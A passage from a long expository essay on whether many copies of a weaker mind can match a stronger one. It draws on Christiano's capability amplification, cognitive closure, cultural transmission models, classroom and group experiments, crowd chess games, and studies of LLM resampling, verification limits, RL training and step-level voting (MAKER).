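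Readers raised several objections to that argument in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion of Deutsch's essay. One was that human intelligence might need four ingredients, of which chimpanzees already have three. The fourth could be small and useless by itself. Another was that the missing ingredient might have little to do with explanation. Chimpanzees have sometimes invented better tools, such as spears for hunting small primates, but the inventions don't seem to last, perhaps because chimpanzees rarely teach each other on purpose.

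Mathematicians can prove that a machine of Babbage's type is a universal computer, which could run any program, but nobody has a comparable proof that people are universal explainers, who could find any explanation. A person may be able to follow every step of a theory without being able to think of it.

In *Capability amplification* (2016), an essay on AI safety, the researcher Paul Christiano discusses ways of combining many copies of a weak agent into a stronger one. He defines an "obstruction" as a way of dividing all possible agents into a lower and an upper group, so that amplifying an agent from the lower group never produces anything as good as one from the upper group. An obstruction is close to a hard barrier, but it depends on how the copies are combined.

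Christiano gives one obstruction that he can prove. Imagine that a man's brain contains an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for every possible sequence of ones and zeros, and that the only way to get an answer is to read him the sequence, one digit per second. If each copy of the man is available for only an hour, no number of copies can reveal the answer for a sequence that takes two hours to read. This barrier prevents the copies from retrieving arbitrary stored information, but it doesn't show that any kind of reasoning is out of reach.

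In Christiano's harder example, copies of a person who has never learned calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each copy works for only one day. Any one copy might not have time to understand the theory. The understanding would have to be spread across a great many copies, who would somehow have to write sentences that explained the theory correctly. Christiano admitted that this sounded hard. He thought the most interesting obstacle to study was a concept slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand.

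Some skills are clearly lost when a task is divided among people. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers translating a sentence without letting any translator see the whole of it. The quality would fall, and if the sentence were divided finely enough, the group could only look up words in a dictionary. He accepts losing such skills if the group can relearn them by other means. He cares more about whether enough copies of a very restricted person, who can answer only the billion most common questions, could become arbitrarily clever as a group or would get stuck.

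Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define when a team is universal with respect to a computation. Roughly, it is universal if an observer who knew what the team and the computation each believed would always adopt the team's beliefs. No fixed team could meet this standard for every computation, so Christiano lets the team grow with the computation's complexity. He does not prove that teams of people are universal in this sense.

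Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, doubted that agents who exist for only a day are above the threshold. He imagined agents who know arithmetic in the morning, can learn algebra by the evening and are then shut down. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. They could do it by blindly operating a computer that ran a cleverer mind, but that shortcut is excluded. Yudkowsky wasn't even sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel.

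Christiano replied that the disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided, and that experiments could help settle it. In the comments, he added that anything people can formalise can be divided among many people, because each can handle a piece of the formal version. On this view, intuition only saves time. The argument works well for checking a long calculation but less well for inventing calculus, because someone has to come up with the formal version first.

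Another commenter suggested that whether many people can match one depends on how long each of them has. A hundred thousand scientists working for a week each could probably match one who worked for a year, but ten million scientists working for ten minutes each couldn't match one who worked for a week, unless they acted as parts of a computer. New arrivals must first learn what the others have found. If that takes two days, a scientist with a week has five days left to add something, while one with ten minutes runs out of time before catching up. Even the scientists with a week would get stuck if the subject grew until it took a week to learn, unless somebody found a shorter way to explain it.

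This threshold is real and sharp, but it exists because Christiano's agents have short lives. An immortal eight-year-old could spend 50 years catching up. The threshold would apply to her only if she forgot the beginning of the subject before she reached the end, which is Shulman's limit again.

### Questions closed to one kind of mind

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn proposed that a mind is "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of that theory. This barrier doesn't depend on quantity. Monkeys may be able to understand things that rats can't, and humans things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to think that the series ends with humans.

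This resembles Chomsky's distinction between problems and mysteries, but McGinn also argued in detail for one case, consciousness. He believed that some natural property of the brain explains it. We can learn about consciousness only by introspection and about brain tissue only by observing the brain. Neither method reveals the property that links the two, and McGinn thought no concept built from what they do reveal would capture it.

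If he was right, adding people wouldn't help, because everyone has the same two sources of information and therefore the same blind spot. More time wouldn't help either. Closure would then be a hard barrier, and it would lie above all humans.

The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry replied in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that McGinn had confused being unable to grasp a theory intuitively with being unable to represent it. People may still be able to write down, test and use a theory they can't grasp intuitively. Nobody can picture the curved four-dimensional spacetime of general relativity, for example, but physicists calculate with it. McGinn's argument concerns what we can grasp intuitively, so it doesn't show that we can't represent the correct theory.

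In later work with the physicist Taner Edis, they emphasised how much people extend their minds with tools and by working together. People use instruments to detect what their senses can't and mathematics to describe what nobody can imagine, and a scientific community can possess a theory that none of its members fully understands. We can therefore learn little about the limits of science from what one unaided brain can do.

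Their reply is a serious problem for McGinn's argument because it shows that a mind's inborn concepts don't automatically limit what a group can achieve. But it shows only that people might be able to state the theory. They also have to find it without blind search. If our way of forming hypotheses led us toward the right theory no better than chance, the theory would be behind a hard barrier even though we could state it.

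None of this helps mice, because they have no notation for writing down what they can't imagine. A rat that could keep a written tally and cross out multiples might get through the prime-number maze without anything like our concept of a prime, but even learning this procedure seems to be beyond a rat.

### Copying what others know

A group's knowledge also depends on how well its members learn from each other. Magnus Enquist and colleagues studied this in *One Cultural Parent Makes No Culture* (2010), a paper on how traditions survive. In a simple version of their argument, each young animal has n teachers, and each teacher who knows a skill passes it on with probability f. If a share x of one generation has the skill, the share in the next generation is

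1 − (1 − fx)^n.

With one teacher each, the skill always dies out unless copying is perfect. With n teachers each, it can survive if f, the chance of learning it from any one teacher who has it, is above 1/n. For two teachers the threshold is 50%, and it is sharp, although animals just above it gain very little. At 49% the skill disappears, at 51% about 8% of the population keeps it, and at 60% about 56% does.

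Complicated skills need much more accurate copying than simple ones. Suppose that a skill has many steps, that a learner picks up each step correctly 90% of the time, and that one mistake ruins the result. If each learner has two teachers, a population can preserve skills of up to 6 steps. Increasing the number of teachers per learner to 20 would raise this limit to 28 steps, but cutting the error rate to 1% per step instead would raise it to 68.

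| Chance of copying each step correctly | Teachers needed per learner to preserve a skill of 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | about 6 × 10^45 |
| 99% | about 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 |

Better copying therefore helps far more than greater numbers, but numbers can still replace it in principle, so the barrier is one of resources. The barrier also depends on how the learners are organised. The table's figures apply when each learner has to get the whole skill from one teacher. A learner who could combine correct steps from different teachers would need only about five of them, even at 90% accuracy per step. All five would fail to convey a given step only once in 100,000 times, so the learner would get all 1,000 steps about 99% of the time.

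The anthropologist Joseph Henrich reached a similar conclusion in a different way in 2004. In his model, most learners end up worse than the expert they copy, but a few surpass the expert by luck, and the next generation copies the best of them. A larger population has more lucky learners, so skills improve if the population is above a critical size and decline if it is below. The critical size grows exponentially as the skill gets harder to copy. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, though archaeologists dispute that explanation. The model depends on the assumption that some learners surpass the expert, since skills could not otherwise improve in a population of any size.

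Thresholds of this kind could explain why human inventions accumulate and chimpanzee inventions disappear, even if individual humans and chimpanzees differ only moderately. They matter less for agents who never die, since these agents can keep a skill without passing it on. They also matter less for eight-year-olds, who can read, because a printed book keeps the same words however many children learn from it. Mice have no books and little ability to teach, so a mouse that had a useful idea about gravity couldn't tell the others. AI systems, at the opposite extreme, can copy each other's notes without error.

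## Tests with groups of people

We can't locate a threshold by argument alone, so it helps to look at attempts to make up for lower ability. Educational researchers have measured how much extra time slower learners need, and others have compared groups with a single able person. None of them was looking for hard barriers, and most of their results concern the resources needed to make up the difference.

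### More time for slower learners

The psychologist John Carroll proposed in 1963 that what separates pupils is mainly how long they take to learn. He defined aptitude as the time a learner needs to master a task under good teaching. Huitt (2006), in *Overview of Classroom Processes*, gives the central formula of Carroll's model as

School learning = f(time spent / time needed).

The time a pupil spends learning depends on how much time the school allows and how long the pupil perseveres. The time needed depends partly on aptitude, and bad teaching increases it, according to EduTech Wiki's *Carroll model of school learning*. A pupil who needs 40 hours to learn fractions and gets 20 will learn them badly, while a classmate who needs 10 will learn them well in the same lessons.

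*Fitting A Model of School Learning to Aptitude and Achievement Data* (Carroll, 1973) reported that a mathematical version of Carroll's model of school learning fitted test results from several school grades well. But we can't use the model to tell whether hard barriers exist. In the model, a pupil who could never learn something would need infinite time, and no school keeps pupils long enough to distinguish that from a very long time.

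The psychologist Benjamin Bloom turned Carroll's idea into a teaching method. In *Learning for Mastery* (1968), he argued that about 95% of pupils could learn a subject to a high level if they had enough time and the right help. In mastery learning, a class studies a short unit and takes a test. Pupils who miss the required mark, often 80%, get more teaching and another test before they go on. Bloom estimated that the slowest learners needed about five times as long as the fastest. He expected the difference to shrink because pupils would understand each unit before starting the next.

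Later measurements were less encouraging. Marshall Arlin and Janet Webster found in 1983 that pupils learned more under mastery learning, but took roughly twice as long as pupils taught in the ordinary way. Arlin also found that the gap in learning time between fast and slow pupils persisted from unit to unit. Slower pupils could reach the standard, so the schoolwork he studied showed no sign of a hard barrier. But a school with a fixed timetable has to take the extra time from something else.

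Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University came closer to Bloom's view in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023). They analysed about 1.3 million answers from more than 6,000 students taking online courses in mathematics, science and languages, from primary school to university. After the lecture or reading but before practice, students in the lower half of a course typically got 55% of questions right and those in the upper half 75%. Yet each practice question seemed to help both groups almost equally, raising accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. The weaker starters needed about 13 practice questions to reach 80%, and the stronger ones needed three or four.

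In Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner*, Koedinger says that people who have had fewer opportunities may find a subject harder at first, but will make as much progress as anyone else if they keep at it. Two later studies support him. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found the same pattern in a large, varied sample of students, though all three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells teaching software. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* examined 612,000 student interactions with a college chemistry course. Students with weaker mathematics knew less at the start, but their rate of learning hardly depended on their preparation.

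The mathematics teacher Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the learning rates were not so similar. Koedinger's team measured them in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is bigger than one from 50% to 55%, which reflects the greater difficulty of removing the last few errors. Measured this way, a student at the 75th percentile of learning rate improved about twice as fast per question as one at the 25th.

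Skycak also thinks the study measured learning too late. Suppose two students know equally little before a lecture. One understands it at once, starts practice answering 75% of questions correctly, and needs three or four questions to reach 80%. The other only partly understands it, starts at 55%, and needs 13 questions. Most people would say the first student learned faster. But the study's method gives them rates of about 0.08 and 0.09 per question, and treats what the first student gained from the lecture as a difference in starting knowledge.

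The estimates also depend on which answers are included. When researchers refitted the model to the same 27 datasets with different amounts of each student's practice, the estimated variation in starting knowledge barely changed, but the estimated variation in learning rates rose by a median of 118% in one version and was several times larger in the other.

Koedinger and colleagues suggest that anyone who has good learning conditions and practices enough will master advanced calculus. Their model could hardly have shown otherwise, because it assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line with practice. Any student whose rate of improvement is above zero therefore eventually reaches any accuracy below 100%. If the log-odds rise by 0.1 per question, a student who starts at 55% will reach 99% after 44 questions. A student whose accuracy would level off at 90% might have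 the same results up to 80%.

So the study is good evidence about how much practice ordinary courses require, but it can't rule out a ceiling. The students also had a lot of help from course designers, who had already split each subject into small skills and written exercises for each. Eight-year-olds might be unable to do that kind of planning themselves.

### Soft and hard ceilings

Skycak argues that people stop at different levels of mathematics because some need smaller steps and more examples, and forget more between lessons. As the material builds up, they spend more of their time revising, so the extra time they need grows. A person's ceiling is "soft" when further practice is worth less than what they could do with the same hours in another field, and becomes "hard" when the practice required would take more waking hours than they have left to live.

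Both are cost barriers in the sense used here, since a student who lived forever would get past either. Skycak makes much the same point in *Q&A*. He doubts that anyone can name a topic beyond most people for any reason other than missing background knowledge, because people can usually break a skill into simpler ones and learn those first. He still insists that speed matters, because people have limited lives and need to earn a living.

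His evidence comes mostly from his own pupils. He taught five eighth-graders who each answered about 4,000 questions before taking a national calculus exam, on which they averaged 3.6 out of 5. He also coached a gifted boy, M, who did about 400 problems over about a year and got the top mark. The comparison is imperfect because M had already spent three years discussing mathematics with him every week. But two of the five eighth-graders also got the top mark, so for them, doing ten times as many problems made up for whatever advantages M had.

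Forgetting could turn the soft ceiling into a harder one. Skycak says that teaching even well-above-average students can feel like writing a program when 10% of the code disappears each day, while M seemed to lose less than 1%. Shulman described a limit that extra time can't raise. If we took Skycak's rates literally and everyone learned new facts equally fast, that limit would be more than ten times as high for M as for the others.

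Skycak also quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who discovered an "abstraction ceiling" in his head as a graduate student in mathematics. Hofstadter said he could not absorb the ideas he needed, then corrected himself and said that perhaps he could, but only very slowly, and that his understanding stayed blurry however often he went back over them. His description could fit a barrier that he would have overcome with enough time, such as 50 years, or one that no amount of time would have overcome. He could not have known which it was after a few years of trying.

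### Groups against their best member

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a large accounting firm can complete more audits than a single accountant. This shows only that a group can do more work of the same kind. To learn whether having more people can make up for lower ability, we need to compare a group with its most able member on the same problem.

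Patrick Laughlin and colleagues did this in 2006 with 760 students at the University of Illinois. The letters A to J each stood for a different digit, and the students had to work out the code. They could propose a sum in letters and receive the answer in letters. For example, anyone who asked for A + A and got A back would know that A was 0. Two hundred students worked alone, and the rest formed 40 groups of each size from two to five.

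The researchers compared each size of group with the best of the same number of people working alone. Groups of three, four and five did better than the best individuals, using fewer attempts and, as The Psychologist reported, more sophisticated equations. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals. According to Scientific American, adding a fourth or fifth person brought no further benefit.

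Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found a similar result with arithmetic puzzles in which letters replace digits. Groups of three outperformed pairs and individuals. They also outperformed the best member of "nominal groups", which the researchers formed on paper from people who had worked separately.

Neither experiment found a task that only a group could do, since individuals can solve such puzzles with more attempts. Groups larger than three did no better than groups of three. This could support hard barriers if it means that only a few people can contribute to a task at once. But every code takes some minimum number of attempts to crack, and groups of three may already have been close to it. A harder puzzle might have let the fourth and fifth members contribute.

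The benefits also depend on the task. Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals* describes an experiment in which teams did well at making words from a set of letters but struggled to write and choose an advertising slogan. When one member finds a long word, the others can see at once that it is right. It is harder to tell whether a slogan is good, so a team may argue about the best suggestion and end up rejecting it.

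The psychologist Daniel Schwartz found stronger evidence that a group can think of something its members would probably have missed on their own. In three experiments published in 1995, secondary-school pupils worked on unfamiliar problems alone or in pairs. In one problem, they had to work out which way the last gear in a row would turn if the first turned clockwise. Most pupils who worked alone imagined each gear in turn or traced the movements with their hands. A quicker, more abstract rule is that the first and last gears turn the same way if the number of gears is odd. Only 14% of individuals discovered this rule, compared with 58% of pairs.

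A pair is more likely than an individual to include a pupil who would have found the rule alone, but that would raise the rate only from 14% to 26% (1 − 0.86² = 0.26), so the conversation itself must have helped. In another of the experiments, pupils drew diagrams of the habitats that various fish need. About 67% of pairs organised the information in a table, compared with 6% of individuals.

By these numbers, about six pupils working separately would have a 58% chance that at least one of them found the gear rule, and about 18 would match the pairs on the fish problem. Two pupils who talked therefore did as well as several times that number who didn't. Neither problem was a hard barrier for single pupils, since some pupils solved each one alone. The result counts against the idea that a group can only have thoughts its best member would have had alone. It is consistent with the narrower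 claim that somebody must hold both parts of a connection in mind, because a partner's remark can put the second part there.

Groups can also solve problems that are beyond each member when the members know different things. Experimenters taught some people only the qualitative side of classical mechanics and others only the calculations, then paired them on problems that neither could solve alone. Working together, they learned to connect the two. But a textbook could have taught each person the missing half just as well, so the obstacle was a lack of knowledge. The claim about hard barriers concerns weaker and stronger minds that start with the same general knowledge.

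### Ten minutes each

In 2018 the research organisation Ought tested a much more restrictive way of sharing work. Christiano had proposed building a strong reasoner from many copies of a person who each work only briefly, and Ought wanted to know how well real people could work this way. Goldhaber and Evans describe the game in *Solving math problems by relay*. A programmer worked on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to somebody who had never seen them. The relay continued until a player computed the right answer, which a website could check automatically.

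Each problem would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four. They spent a total of 48 hours, an average of about 72 minutes per problem. That would have been enough for one person to solve many of them, but the time was unevenly spread, and only 25 problems had more than five players.

In the longest relay, 41 players did nearly seven hours of work. The relay failed because a one-line bug recorded the first digit of a number incorrectly and nobody corrected it. Another problem had 13 attempts, and the final answer was wrong by about one part in a hundred million.

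One of the players described opening a ten-page document that took the whole ten-minute turn to read. The turns that went well had a clear next step. On a problem about prime numbers, for instance, an earlier player had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number was prime. Another player could write that test without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug was much harder, because it often required understanding both the problem and all the code.

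This somewhat supports the commenter who argued that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match one scientist with a week. But the relay doesn't show that the problems can't be divided. Goldhaber and Evans note that the players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies with practice. Some players started to label and tidy their notes, and a reader suggested having one player in every few do only that. Goldhaber drew no general conclusion, saying that the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the failures.

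The experiment didn't compare weaker minds with stronger ones either. Each player could probably have solved the problem alone in an hour or so, and lacked only the time. At most, the relay shows that dividing a task among people with short turns can be very inefficient, though its four successes show that this approach can sometimes work.

### One champion against a crowd

Chess seems to be a cleaner test, since a champion is clearly stronger than almost everyone else and each game has a definite result. In 1996, the former world champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd that voted on its moves. When Garry Kasparov agreed to a similar game in 1999, the organisers worried that the crowd would make an obvious blunder and lose quickly, so they gave it much more help.

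More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played chess as a team against Garry Kasparov. Four young experts, including a grandmaster, recommended moves, and the team had 18 hours to discuss and vote on each move it made. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

The crowd's size probably doesn't explain why the game was close. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, was one of the four advisers. She collected the best suggestions from the forum in a single tree of possible moves, and the crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. A group of Russian grandmasters also published analysis and shared ideas with her, while other players used chess programs. At move 46, 9% of voters ignored all the advisers and chose a move that would have lost at once.

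After move 50, the crowd had a position that a computer later proved was a draw with perfect play. It lost the draw at move 54 by following Krush and the forum, although each of the other three advisers had recommended a move that would have saved the game. Good organisation therefore let thousands of people use the work of their strongest members, but it also spread one expert's mistake to everyone.

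Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played a still larger crowd in 2025, and this time the game was a draw. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the players cast 508,000 votes over six weeks. That averages fewer than four votes per player and about 16,000 for each of the crowd's moves, so only a minority of the players voted on any given move. The crowd also had five titled coaches, including one grandmaster. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) gives the coaches part of the credit for the crowd's solid play.

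By then, chess programs had been far stronger than any human for years, and a player with a phone could have consulted one. It is unclear how much this affected the votes. On the fifth move, 35% of voters chose a move that gave away a piece, and that move lost to a sound alternative by only 700 votes. Many people were evidently not following a program then, though a small, well-informed minority could still have decided a vote that close.

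One draw is also weak evidence that the crowd was as strong as Carlsen. He thought it had played soundly but without much ambition, which is a sensible way to avoid losing. Results of other games against crowds vary. Paul mentions in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024. Carlsen drew with a Norwegian crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beat another in 2014.

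These games don't test a hard barrier, because the crowds contained strong players and had even stronger ones advising them. A fairer test would admit only weak players and ban coaches and computers. It would also have to ban checking every possible continuation, because that blind search would eventually find perfect play. As with Condorcet's voters, a larger crowd would not help if nearly all the players overlooked the same threat.

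### What a failed trial can show

A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. If ten ordinary players reliably beat a champion without help, then ten are enough for that task. If they fail, a hundred might be enough, or the same ten might need better notes or another year. Even if 40 teams try a task and all fail, we can only be 95% confident that a team of that kind has less than about a 7% chance of success. We can't tell whether the task is impossible for them, because a one-in-a-million chance would also almost always produce 40 failures.

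AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions a year when a third of the entrants in the Putnam competition, a six-hour university mathematics contest, scored zero and somebody scored 100. Some of those who scored zero might have solved a problem with another day, and others perhaps never would have, but the scores don't distinguish between them. No study has given people unlimited time, and the longest one described here lasted a few years.

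The participants were also very similar, given the range of minds the original question covers. They shared a language and much of their schooling, and AI Impacts notes that human brains are nearly identical to one another compared with those of other animals. These experiments could not have detected a hard barrier between mice and humans, because all the participants were human. The results do make it less likely that there are many hard barriers between ordinary adults on everyday problems, where extra time or a well-organised group often helped.

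The eight-year-olds lie between these cases and could be tested directly. Researchers could teach a large class bookkeeping, give the children a small shop's accounts and let them decide how to divide the work. Success would show that a group of eight-year-olds can do accounts of that size. If the children failed, the researchers could try a larger class or a longer trial, but the children would start to grow up before anyone could be sure that more time wouldn't help.

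## Tests with AI models

Unlike a schoolchild, an AI model doesn't develop during an experiment, and anyone who has a copy can run it thousands of times from the same starting point. Researchers can therefore put more weaker minds on a problem than any school or chess website could supply. They have had many copies each try the whole problem separately, several copies vote on each small step, and teams of copies divide up the work and exchange messages.

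These experiments use large language models, which write text one piece at a time and usually choose each piece partly at random. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers, and a model that fails on one try may succeed on the next.

### Many independent tries

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on one try has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 separate tries, and a more than 99.99% chance in 1,000.

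In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems that at least one try solves, grows with the number of tries. On a set of real software faults, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one try each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one try. Five tries from the DeepSeek model solved more of the faults than one try from either of two stronger models, for less than a third of the price. All these models are now badly out of date, but the experiment is still a clear case of many tries making up for lower ability.

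Extra tries helped much less on some problems than on others. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one try each and 7.1% with 10,000 tries each. If it had had the same 0.02% chance on every problem, 10,000 tries would have solved about 86% of them. The model must have had a reasonable chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest.

Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 tries per problem. Of all the results, this comes closest to a hard barrier, but 10,000 failures on a problem show only that the chance of solving it is probably below 0.03% per try. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. If so, they lacked knowledge that the other models had, and a fair test for a hard barrier would have to give them that knowledge.

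The paper's title refers to the infinite monkey theorem, but random trial is one of the shortcuts this report excludes. A working program is far too long to find by chance in 10,000 tries, so Gemma-2B's 7.1% counts. Pythia-160M's rise from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems with 10,000 tries is harder to interpret, because the researchers checked only the final answer. That answer is often a short number, so some of the successes were probably lucky guesses.

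High coverage also helps only if somebody can pick out the right answer. The researchers could check programs by running tests. For the mathematics problems, they tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. With 10,000 tries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 98.4% of the problems, but the best of these methods chose the right answer only 41.4% of the time, up from 40.5% with 100 tries. A right answer that turns up once in 1,000 tries loses a vote to a wrong one that turns up 50 times.

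### When the checker makes mistakes

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, because tests cover only some of the inputs it might receive. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limits what extra tries can achieve.

Suppose a weak model writes a correct program on 10% of its tries and a wrong program that passes the tests on another 5%. The tests reject the other 85%. The model keeps trying until a program passes, then submits that program.

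| Tries allowed | Hands in a correct program | Hands in a wrong program | Hands in nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 5 | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 100 | 67% | 33% | almost never |

More tries make it more likely that some program passes, but the odds that a passing program is correct stay at 10 to 5. The weak model can therefore never get above 10/(10 + 5), or about 67%, so a stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first try will always beat it. In general, no number of tries lets a weaker model match one try by a stronger model that is right more often than the weaker model's passing answers are.

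Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took programs that had passed the original tests of two programming benchmarks and ran them on much larger sets of hidden tests. The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with infinitely many tries.

Mistakes can also make it worth stopping early. When the researchers counted a wrong program as doing harm, the best number of tries was often below ten, even though they set no penalty for extra tries. Models tend to solve easy problems quickly, so the problems left after many tries are mostly hard, and a program that finally passes on one of these is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good, it was sometimes best for a weak model not to try at all.

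This apparently hard ceiling depends on the checker and on the rule of submitting the first program that passes. A second set of tests that caught half of the wrong programs would raise the ceiling in the example from 67% to 80%, enough to beat the stronger model. The weak model could also collect 100 passing programs, run them all on the same new input, and accept the output that most of them gave. If two-thirds of the programs were correct on every problem, that vote would nearly always be right, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. It would fail on problems where most of the passing programs shared a mistake. Stroebl and colleagues found that a minority of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect they measured, and those are the tasks where a shared mistake is most likely to pass the tests.

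### What training adds

Companies also use repeated tries to train models. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks them, and the training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. The model before training and the somewhat more able model afterwards are quite close to the pair of agents in Carlsmith's puzzle. If the untrained model can solve everything that the trained one can, given enough tries and a checker, no hard barrier separates them.

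*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 study known as Limit-of-RLVR, which found that standard training often made models more likely to succeed on the first try. But when the trained and untrained versions both had many tries, the trained one solved no more problems, and sometimes fewer.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school mathematics problems that the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right after it. When the untrained model tried each problem 64 times, it was right on 23.5% of tries and solved all 29 problems at least once. Much of the benefit of short training came from teaching the model to present its answers in the right format. Longer training also produced a modest improvement in reasoning.

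These were easy problems, though, and on hard ones the number of tries matters a great deal. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the untrained model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, the chance becomes 82%. A researcher who gave the untrained model 1,000 tries would almost certainly see no success and might conclude that training had added a new ability. A researcher who gave it ten million tries would conclude that training had only made a rare success common. In both cases, the barrier is the number of tries the untrained model needs, which is about a million on average.

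The same arithmetic explains why this kind of training can get stuck. If all the model's attempts at a problem are wrong, the checker has nothing to reward, so the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this. In the example, the untrained model would solve a five-step problem about once in 32 tries, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on five-step problems raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would solve the 20-step problem 12% of the time. However, somebody has to choose the sequence, and a model trained this way is no longer the same weaker agent.

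There is fairly good evidence that ordinary training mostly makes a model's existing successes more common, at least on problems the untrained model occasionally solves. It doesn't follow that the much larger differences between generations of models are of the same kind.

### Voting on a million small steps

In the 20-step example, the untrained model fails because its errors accumulate before anyone checks the result. If copies of the model voted on each step, they could remove most errors as they arose. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution has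 2^D − 1 moves. Earlier tests had found that even the best models of 2025 solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, in 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

Fresh copies of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, worked out each move separately. Each copy received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking new copies until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, because such replies often came from confused reasoning.

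Suppose that each copy is right with probability p and that all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. With one error in 1,000, about what gpt-4.1-mini achieved on short replies, using a single copy per move would give about a 1 in 10^456 chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise that to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%.

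The method also works for much less reliable copies, but it requires more resources. The table shows what would be needed for a 95% chance of completing all the moves.

| Chance that one copy is right | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | about 21,000 |
| 50% or less | no lead is enough | |

This is Condorcet's threshold again, and the number of copies needed rises steeply as their accuracy approaches it. If the wrong copies give different answers, voting can succeed even when most copies are wrong, because the right answer only needs to be more common than any one wrong answer.

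MAKER needed at least three votes for each move, so it ran the model more than 3.1 million times. For a task with s steps, the number of runs grows in proportion to s × ln s, only slightly faster than s itself. If each copy errs once in 1,000 times, a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of four votes instead of three. Voting on complete solutions would fail, because practically none of them would be right.

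The formula assumes that copies make mistakes independently, which may not have been true for a few moves. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. When the researchers kept the long and badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than independent mistakes would explain. If most copies had made the same mistake on even one move, the attempt would have failed.

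MAKER shows that many copies of a weak model can do a job that defeats a stronger model working alone. It shows less about intelligence, because the copies were given both the strategy and the division into moves. A clockwork machine given that strategy could also solve the puzzle, so by the test proposed earlier, the instructions account for the success. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which means carrying out a plan, from insight, which means finding one, and they set out to test only execution. Models often suggest the same strategy themselves, but the Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with a known solution.

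In early experiments, they also had models propose ways of splitting a task in two, vote on the proposals and repeat the process on each part. They report promising results on multiplying long numbers, another task with well-known methods. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps, or can be divided only by a method that would take too many resources to find. A hard barrier between two models would probably have to involve such a problem.

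### Teams that exchange messages

Agents that talk to each other could in principle work out the division themselves. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of work, including financial analysis, web research and programming. Its preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, with at most four agents in a team. In some teams the members worked separately and a final step combined their results. In others they reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both.

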